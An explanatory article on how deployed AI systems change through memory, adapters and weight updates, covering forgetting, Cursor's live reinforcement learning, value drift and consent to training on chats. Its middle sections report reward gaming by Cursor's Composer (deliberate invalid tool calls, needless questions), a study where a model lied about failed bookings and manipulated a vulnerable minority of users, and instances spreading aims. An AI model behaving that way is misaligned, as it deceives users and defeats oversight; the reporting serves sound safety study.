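# Lasting changes to deployed AI systems: consent, privacy, evaluation and reversibility

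## How a deployed AI system can change

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or part of another product. The developer trains the model and the deployer offers or runs it in a service, though one company often does both. These systems can change after release, sometimes as a result of use. For example, a preference that a user states may shape answers months later, and the whole product may adopt a style of answer that thousands of users reward. Developers, deployers and regulators have to decide whether systems should change in this way. They also have to decide what to settle before a change becomes permanent, including who agreed to it, what it retains about people, how it was tested, whether it can be undone and who approved it.

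### Weights, training and the freeze

The model in such a system is a neural network whose weights, the numbers inside it, determine how it responds. Training starts with random weights. For each example, a program measures the error in the network's output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a long first phase of training on large amounts of text, developers adjust the weights further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations from other sources. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a score for each one, the reward signal, makes similar answers more or less likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, this training happens in large batches before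 release, so praising the model during a chat does not change its weights.

The developer stops training, saves a copy of the weights at that moment (a checkpoint), tests it and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and identifies the freeze as the step that makes the tested model and the released model the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Users can tell it about events in July, but under this cycle doing so does not change its weights.

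### Four places for one correction

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to install a library, and the assistant runs npm. The project uses pnpm, a different program for the same job, so the programmer types a correction. That correction can end up in one or more of four places.

| Place | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Can a person read it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
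| Current conversation | Until the conversation ends, or sooner | The user in that conversation | Yes | Start a new conversation |
| Memory store | Until someone edits or deletes it | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Usually, though sometimes only in part | Delete the entry and its sources |
| Adapter | Until someone detaches or retrains it | Everyone whose requests run through it | No | Detach the whole adapter |
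| Shared weights | Until later training or a rollback overrides it | Every user of the model | No | Restore an earlier checkpoint, retrain, or attempt unlearning |

The correction works within the conversation because the model receives the text so far with each new request. Nothing else has changed, so the next session starts without it. The correction may be lost even sooner in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which compacts long sessions to save space. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that instructions given only in conversation can disappear at that point.

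A memory store keeps text or other records outside the weights and supplies them to the model in later sessions. By default, Claude Code writes its own notes from users' corrections and saves them in a folder on the user's machine. Each new session on the same project loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the assistant opens more detailed files when it needs them. The notes are plain text, so a programmer can find and delete a particular line, such as one about pnpm. Users can also put a correction in a project file, CLAUDE.md, which teams share along with their code, so it reaches colleagues who never saw the conversation. Either way, the model treats the text as context, which makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

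ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect in full. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it selects what seems relevant to a reply. An older version keeps a list of separate items, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary. The summary that users see may omit some of what the system can use. Deletion takes several steps because the same detail can be in more than one source. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, and the option to stop mentioning a fact leaves its source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. On personal accounts with the model-improvement setting switched on, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models, so a remembered detail can become training data.

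An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train on top of an unchanged model. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a matrix of original weights W stays fixed, and the system computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 in total. A deployer could train an adapter on one team's corrections and load it only for that team. Nobody could then find a single correction, such as the pnpm rule, among the numbers or remove it alone. Detaching the adapter restores the original model but also discards everything else the team taught it.

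The correction reaches the shared weights if the developer gathers it with many others, turns them into demonstrations or reward signals, and updates the model for everyone, including people who are content with npm. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), experience stored in the weights needs no lookup and may generalise beyond the case that produced it, but its scope becomes hard to determine, and tracing or deleting a single record is much harder than in an external store. The developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but doing so also removes every other improvement made since.

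### What counts as lasting adaptation

Lasting adaptation is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that persists after the conversation or task that caused it. A memory store, an adapter or the shared weights can hold such a change.

This definition covers the whole system, but some researchers would choose a different one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term continual learning for changes to the weights and treats memory features separately, because anyone can delete a harmful document while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference matters a great deal for reversibility, but it is a poor guide to how much behaviour can change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that saved verdicts and corrections from its work in an external memory. Its weights stayed fixed,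 so testing them alone would have shown no change. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version with a static document store, and the method solved 22 of 84 tasks that had gone unsolved before.

A change of input falls outside the definition. If the programmer uploads a different file or rewords the request, the answer may differ, but the old request in a fresh session would still get the old kind of answer. Releasing a new model also falls outside the definition, because it openly replaces the system instead of altering it in place. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has its own name, price and identifier, and a business can test it before switching to it. A new model may have been trained on users' conversations, which raises separate questions of consent and privacy.

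Editing a system prompt, the standing text that a deployer places before every conversation, is a borderline case. Suppose complaints about npm pile up and the deployer adds an instruction to check which installer a project uses. This adds to the model's input without changing its weights. It still counts as a lasting change, because users did not write the instruction and their old requests now get different answers long after the complaints that led to it. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes editing the system prompt as the widespread present fix for failures in deployment. If the deployer had edited the prompt because the company changed its name, the edit would be ordinary configuration, since no conversation or task would have caused it.

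A shared notes file usually counts as a lasting change too. Anthropic advises teams to add to one such file, CLAUDE.md, when the assistant makes the same mistake a second time, which ties the entry to a particular piece of work. It is less clear how far the entry's effect extends. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a repair rule from boundary-condition errors, which occur at the edge of a permitted range. Through a shared memory, the rule may later enter the agent's prompts for sorting problems, where it may not apply.

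A silently replaced checkpoint is the most awkward case, because the product keeps its name while the weights behind it change. If the developer trained the new checkpoint on users' reactions, the change is lasting adaptation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this for its coding model. If the deployer swapped in a cheaper checkpoint to save money, the change falls outside the definition because no conversation caused it. Users cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to ask for notice, testing and a way to restore the previous checkpoint in both.

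### Readable, bounded, personal

The risk of a change depends on more than where in the system it occurs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses three further distinctions, all matters of degree. A change is readable if a person can inspect what the system retained, and opaque otherwise. It is bounded if something limits how far the system can move from the checkpoint that evaluators tested, and unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far. It is personal if it affects only the user whose conversation caused it, and shared if it reaches others. The essay rates the risks as much more severe when updates are both opaque and unbounded, and treats opaque memories shared across many copies of a model as a further danger.

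These properties do not correspond exactly to the four places. An adapter is opaque but can be personal, and its small size restricts what it can hold. Claude Code limits the length of the notes it loads at startup, but a short note can still have a large effect. One line telling the assistant to skip the tests could affect its work more than pages of advice on style. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) lists the ability to inspect external memory, edit it and transfer it between agents as a strength. This portability is also a drawback, because an agent whose acquired habits are stored in files can spread them by copying the files, which the essay on safety considers easier than stealing weights.

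### Catastrophic forgetting

If weights can absorb corrections, an obvious plan is to keep training the deployed model a little every day. This is called continual learning, in which a model learns from new experience after deployment without being retrained from scratch. Its oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. This happens because different skills share weights. Training on new examples changes whichever weights reduce the error on those examples, and that error doesn't measure the older skills that rely on the same weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traces the literature on the problem back to 1989.

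How bad it is depends on the model and the method. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) catalogues earlier studies, among them one in which forgetting grew with model size and another in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then checked it on six benchmarks of older abilities. Reinforcement learning left the older scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new tasks and lost much more. They explain the gap by how far the model's behaviour moves, which they measure with the KL divergence. For an input x, with π₀(y|x) as the original model's probability of giving output y and π(y|x) as the updated model's,

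KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

summed over the possible outputs and averaged over inputs from the new task. This quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find solutions nearby. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, saw the same advantage in two other comparisons of model families, Llama and Qwen, and also credit the use of the model's own outputs.

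Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning is to blame for forgetting. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used to calculate it. On a tool-use task, a gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower than an aggressive one but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. A developer who looked only at the new score would have chosen the more damaging setting. Gentle settings did not always prevent forgetting. On bar examination questions, the best compromise for supervised fine-tuning still lost 9.9 points of older ability, compared with 5.4 for a method that trains on the model's own outputs. Neither the distance the weights moved nor the error on the new task distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. Forgetting now looks more manageable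 than it did a year ago, at least in models of up to 14 billion weights, but developers have to test the old abilities to detect it.

Those abilities include safety behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that what a model learns about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss they measured was on tests that require written answers, including tests of whether the model refuses harmful prompts and resists attempts to talk it out of its rules.

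IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three broad approaches researchers have for reducing forgetting: replaying earlier data, limiting how far important weights can shift, and adding capacity for new skills. Replay doesn't require the original training data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replaying general web text greatly reduced forgetting without slowing the new learning. Even if forgetting were solved, there would still be reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, says that static weights build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

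### Products in late 2026

Developers still release the leading models as numbered versions. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new ones within a ten-day period in November 2026. Most adaptation from use happens in memory outside the model. ChatGPT and Claude Code both remember details about their users, and Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that a new company, First Person Labs, wants to make models even more personal.

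Trained forms of memory are also beginning to appear. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers fit adapters to its Gemini models. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a research system that goes further by updating a LoRA adapter while the agent works, with each update building on the last within an episode. If the system discarded the adapter when the episode ended, the changes to the weights would not last. Engram (2026), a startup that announced $98 million in funding in June, trains a compact, continuously improving memory for each customer and is testing its models with Microsoft inside Microsoft 365. Such a memory belongs to one organisation, as a notes file might, but a manager cannot expect to open it and delete a line.

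Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning from use. It reports that stored memories and revised instructions are already coming into use, often with a person approving each change, because they are easy to inspect and reverse. It predicts that routine updates to the weights will become established first in high-volume work with clear feedback. Coding fits that description well because programs run or fail, and developers keep or rewrite suggested changes.

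## Should deployed systems learn from live use?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has already trained two of its models, Tab and Composer, on users' reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. The training changes weights that all users share.

The case for training on live use is that simulated users differ from real ones, real reactions carry useful information, and frequent updates keep the training data matched to the current model. The case against is that everyday use rewards many things besides good conduct, and developers cannot reliably predict how a model will generalise from those rewards. On the present evidence, live learning is easiest to defend for narrow tasks where users can quickly tell whether the result is good, and much harder to defend where the reward is a user's approval and the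 user cannot check what the system did.

### Real users and simulated ones

Developers train agents largely in simulators, where many copies can attempt the same task at once. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that many skills cannot be taught this way, because nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times, and the outcome may take years to arrive. The essay adds that a model's real mistakes, and the uses organisations find for it, appear only in deployment. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a more general view, the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes it as the idea that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system must keep updating its approximations. Others expect larger models to make up the difference.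 The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, thinks that scaling present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Cursor's own argument is narrower. Jackson and colleagues write that a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but that the programmer is much harder to model.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people playing the same role. The study used τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. The simulated customers volunteered more details and complained less. When GPT-4o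 played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's turns.

These participants were paid to play a role, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to coding. A simulator can also be useful without imitating people faithfully. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap (2026)* describes UserRL, a system that trained a mid-sized model entirely with simulated users and did well in tests with real people. So the premise holds, at least for customer service, but it supports checking a model with real people as much as training on them. Zhou and colleagues recommend broad comparisons in simulation, followed by a smaller set of tasks with people.

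### What reactions reveal

The same experiment gives some support to the idea that real reactions carry information. τ-bench scores each conversation automatically by checking whether the agent left the database in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. They judged 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A model trained on the automatic score alone would miss a good deal of what customers care about.

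Reactions can be informative even when users don't mean them as feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. They used the recordings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. The recordings raised its accuracy from 55% with the text alone to 64%.

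Ordinary conversation gives a less reliable signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback, such as requests for clarification, in two large collections of real chats. Training on the content of this feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer and more complex ones. Code editors provide a clearer signal because programmers keep or delete the model's suggestions.

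### How Tab learns from accepted suggestions

Tab shows how a company can turn such verdicts into training. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and for each one it either suggests an edit or shows nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

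0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore stays silent when it is unlikely to be right. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. In its standard form, the direction in which to move the weights θ is

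∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the current model does a in that state. The average E covers actions that the current model takes. After one update, the stored reactions belong to the previous model, so they no longer give an accurate estimate. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy. Cursor gets it by releasing each new checkpoint to users and collecting fresh reactions, which takes between an hour and a half and two hours per round.

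This explains the premise about frequent updates, but that premise is weaker than the other two. A simulator can produce fresh data from the current model at any time, so developers need rapid releases only once they have decided to learn from real people. Some delay is also acceptable. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about a later version of Composer, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks describes simulated training that continues on slightly stale data. He thinks the loss may be a few percent, and that using computers more efficiently more than makes up for it.

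The Tab model trained on live reactions made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones. Tab is close to an ideal case for live learning because each suggestion is small, the user sees all of it, and rejecting it takes very little effort.

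### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does much more than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project, so users' reactions are harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle with five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from these interactions and converts the responses into reward signals.
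3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users, and the cycle begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. Each update needs a large batch of interactions because the signal is noisy even when the data is fresh. Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

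Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures may also overlap with the reward, which comes partly from the model's edits. A bad edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed the problem yet.

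Live learning also has a limited role in making Composer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that it is currently "pretty inefficient" and can only improve a model that is already good, since people won't use a bad one. In a simulator, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, which helps show whether an attempt succeeded because it was good or because the task was easy. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and a failure wastes the user's time as well as computing time. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, which announces a later version, attributes that version's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

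### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Cursor found two cases in Composer's live training, and both came from gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward.

The first involved tool calls, the requests by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls. A failed task could earn a negative reward but a discarded one earned nothing, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

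In the other, subtler case, Composer lost reward for bad edits but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions were useful, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward formula.

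Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this sort of gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but people with work to do will notice that the work isn't getting done. The argument has some merit. Cassano says that models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation and use tricks there that they don't use in production, and live training removes that particular problem.

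However, neither of Cursor's examples shows users catching the gaming. Cursor threw away the examples with broken calls, so any annoyance they caused could not affect the reward. Cursor says it caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and a developer could also monitor the rate of editing in a simulator. The company also argues, correctly, that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether the reward captures that is the question in dispute. Real users are a useful check on gaming that annoys them, but they offer little protection against gaming that pleases them or that they cannot see.

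### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that kind of gaming in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and further training made the approved answers more likely. The settings included therapy-like conversations, political questions, advice about risky behaviour, and travel bookings.

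When every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In the best-known result, from the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users exploitable, meaning that they would reward encouragement of things such as drug use or violence. The model's background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes did not say that the users were gullible.

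A simple formula shows why a small minority can be enough. If J₁ is the average reward from the exploitable users and J₂ the average from the rest, training maximises

J = 0.02J₁ + 0.98J₂.

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can raise J₁ without lowering J₂. Shrinking the exploitable group weakens the signal but doesn't remove the incentive.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced outright lies with subtler attempts to steer users away from booking. Common tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people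 what they want to hear) often showed no increase after training. When 2% of users were exploitable, these tests showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the rules that determined their ratings. They argue only that a minority of real people plausibly gives this kind of feedback. The models were also small by present standards, although the harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it would do so in a product.

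Later findings by Zhou and colleagues are a reason for caution about any result from simulated users, including this one. They measured how closely a simulator's ratings match real people's. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the users' ratings in the setting on risky behaviour, scored 75.7, compared with 97.4 for people. Real people might be quicker to punish bad advice, though they couldn't see a hidden booking error either. Composer's two tricks show that gaming does occur with real users, in milder forms, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. None of this tested whether a model trained on real people's feedback would single out a vulnerable few, so that result has been shown only in simulation.

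Some users would also teach the model bad behavior on purpose. Transformer points out that bad actors could easily train a model to be racist if it updated its weights whenever it received feedback. Frozen weights prevent this without anyone having to identify the bad actors.

### Three routes to changed values

Learning from use could also change a model's values, meaning the aims its behaviour favours across many situations. This is a deeper worry than reward gaming, which is a fault in particular behaviours. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, posted in June 2026 by researchers associated with Aether, a small AI safety organisation, describes three ways a model's values could change.

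**Uncontrolled generalisation.** Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove those that encourage bad conduct. After release, users assign the tasks, and the system is rewarded for succeeding at them. The post compares this with how jobs may change people, making staff who bill by the hour less honest about their time and salespeople more manipulative. It cites a 2026 experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The effects may also reach beyond the assigned work. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and the triggers are hard to foresee. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

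This route has the most direct experimental support of the three. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. The Aether researchers suggest that developers could add a little character training each day before redeploying the model, to reinforce the traits they intend it to have. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that such methods will improve.

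**Reflection on goals.** An agent that can save its conclusions might reason about its own aims and keep the result. According to the post, this is likely to involve value systematisation, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person might begin with common-sense morality and become a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. An agent might do the same if its goals conflict, as when being helpful would require being dishonest, or if human preferences give no clear guidance in a situation. Its developer may also ask it to reflect, as Anthropic does in the constitution it wrote for Claude. A change in the agent's picture of the world could also prompt this. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, concluded that personal identity amounts to no more than psychological continuity, and went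 on to argue that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people.

Lasting adaptation would let such conclusions accumulate across chats, but it is uncertain whether they would alter an agent's highest-level aims. A companion post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, considers two reasons they might not. Agents may reflect only on how to reach their goals, and good initial training may keep those goals stable. The post proposes experiments, such as giving a model conflicting goals and watching how it resolves them. For now, the argument that goals could change this way relies mostly on an analogy with people.

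**Spread between instances.** At present, one running copy of a model (an instance) usually needs people's help to influence other instances. Some users have taken prompts that recreate a particular chatbot persona, pasted them into new chats and posted them online, sometimes at the persona's urging. If instances shared a memory store or updates to their weights, a change in one could reach the rest directly. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that this would favour the wrong values, because an instance that aims at long-term influence, unlike one with more modest aims, has a reason to pass its aims on to later instances.

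The routes could also reinforce one another. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to the same series, describes an agent that picks up a bad goal during a task, develops it through reflection into one that lasts after the task ends, and passes it on through shared memory.

Good changes can persist too. The Aether researchers note that a developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could retrain it quickly. Monitors could inspect what the agent has stored, and an honest agent with a record of its past actions could explain them better. They also warn that a method that teaches skills well may not work as well for alignment.

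### Written notes and tested snapshots

One of two intermediate positions between frozen systems and unrestricted learning would let deployed systems learn, but only in ways that people can read and limit. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends agents much like Claude Code, which keeps plain-text notes. If Composer's habit of asking needless questions had been a line in such notes, an engineer could have deleted it.

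*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes could replace live weight updates for most practical purposes. In its example, a model can hold a million tokens of text at once and needs half of that for its current task. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the remaining 500,000 tokens last 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. Customers also don't have to retrain their own version of the weights with every release. According to the essay, writing good notes is hard because the model must judge what a fresh copy of itself would not already know.

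Developers can put the lessons of reinforcement learning into words too. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a 2026 method by Biddulph and Carroll in which one model reads another's answers and their rewards, then writes an improved system prompt. Anyone can read the resulting strategies, but the method performs worse than training the weights, and a single prompt may be too small to hold everything useful. The essay on Patel's website argues that learning must eventually change the weights, because a store that grows with every user can't scale and because compressing experience helps a model to generalise. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument about inventing whole new fields of knowledge. Neither argument is a reason to avoid using notes for ordinary office work, where an agent mostly needs to remember facts and preferences.

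The other intermediate position is to keep opaque, unbounded learning inside the lab. The Aether researchers think companies may do this with their most capable learners, giving access only to trusted partners and releasing snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. Customers would then get a fixed model that had benefited from continual learning. The researchers doubt this arrangement would last if open-source developers released much more capable learning agents. It would also leave the lab's own staff and systems exposed to any harmful behavior the learner developed.

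A model that learned only from a lab's staff and partners would also miss many of the reactions that make real use informative, because these people are not typical users. The lab could instead collect reactions to the released snapshot, but that snapshot would be older than the internal version. If testing took weeks, the internal version might have changed many times before the reactions arrived. Cursor releases new checkpoints every few hours to avoid this mismatch.

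## Consent to training on people's conversations

Learning from live use requires a steady supply of conversations and user reactions. A developer who trains on them needs users' consent or another lawful basis. Most developers of consumer chatbots train on chats by default, unless the user finds a setting and switches it off.

Users can meaningfully consent to training on their conversations only for purposes the developer can describe in advance, and only if they understand that withdrawing consent will not undo past training. Most current settings do not meet these conditions. In Europe, developers generally rely instead on legitimate interest, a different legal ground with its own requirements.

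### What makes consent valid

The EU defines consent in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Under Article 4, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds that people can withdraw it at any time. Under a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, consent is invalid if any element is missing.

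Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her migraines and, in a separate conversation, about a bug in her code. The developer wants to train on both conversations.

To get a user's informed consent, the developer can tell her who may read her chats, how long it will keep them, and that they will help train its next model. It can't tell her what the model will learn from them, because isolating one conversation's effect on the weights is practically impossible. That uncertainty need not rule out consent. Patients can agree to a drug trial without knowing its results because they know what the trial is for. But she can't give informed consent to a purpose the developer hasn't thought of yet, so a phrase like "improve our services" is too open-ended. Many users also lack the background to judge the risks. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites a UK study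 in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of them.

Specific consent means a separate choice for each purpose. Christakis points out that developers routinely group several purposes under one label: training future models, adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training, building safety filters, and analysing how people use the product. The technology doesn't require this, and a developer could offer a separate switch for each purpose. It could also let the woman share the chat about her code while keeping the one about her migraines private.

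Consent is freely given if the user can refuse without losing out. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that asks customers about their sexual orientation or political beliefs. Customers may think they have to answer to get the films, so their consent is "tied" and not free. Consent would also be tied if a company made users agree to training before its chatbot would answer them, because the chatbot can answer without anyone training on the conversation.

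Revocability is the hardest element of consent to satisfy in substance. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. A developer can therefore meet the rule by leaving the woman's chats out of future training. The existing weights would still retain whatever the model had learned from them, which is difficult to remove. The developer should tell her this before she agrees.

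### What developers' policies offered in 2025

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links to narrower policies and FAQs, and opening new accounts to find the documents that users see there. They labelled the relevant passages by hand, avoiding language models because of the risk of errors, and a second team member reviewed each person's labels. The categories came mainly from California's consumer privacy law, with some from the GDPR and some new ones for AI training.

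King and colleagues concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Anthropic joined the other five in September 2025, shortly before publication. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which states that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models.

The companies differed more in whether they let users opt out. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, while the policies of Amazon and Meta did not specify a way to do so. A table in the paper lists an opt-out for Google, but the text describes no clear way to use one. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, or three years if human reviewers had read them. Unlike consumers' chats, business customers' data was generally left out of training unless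 they opted in.

It took trained researchers considerable effort to establish all this. OpenAI alone described its practices across at least six documents. King and colleagues found that companies often put important facts in secondary pages, and that most do not email customers when those pages change. This makes it hard for even a careful reader to give informed consent. The study covers what companies disclose, so it cannot show which chats they actually used.

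### The picture in 2026

Christakis repeated the exercise in February 2026 for five chatbots, comparing their policies, help pages and settings. The table gives the main results.

| Service | Training on chats by default | How to refuse | What refusal costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | A setting, a privacy portal or a temporary chat | History stays, but rating an answer releases the whole conversation for training |
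| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Switch off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | New chats no longer stay in the user's history |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | A setting or an incognito chat | No features lost, but chats flagged for safety may still train safety models |
| Grok | Yes | A setting or a private chat | Access stays, but rating an answer releases the conversation |
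| DeepSeek | Unclear | The policy mentions an opt-out without a clear path to it | Unclear |

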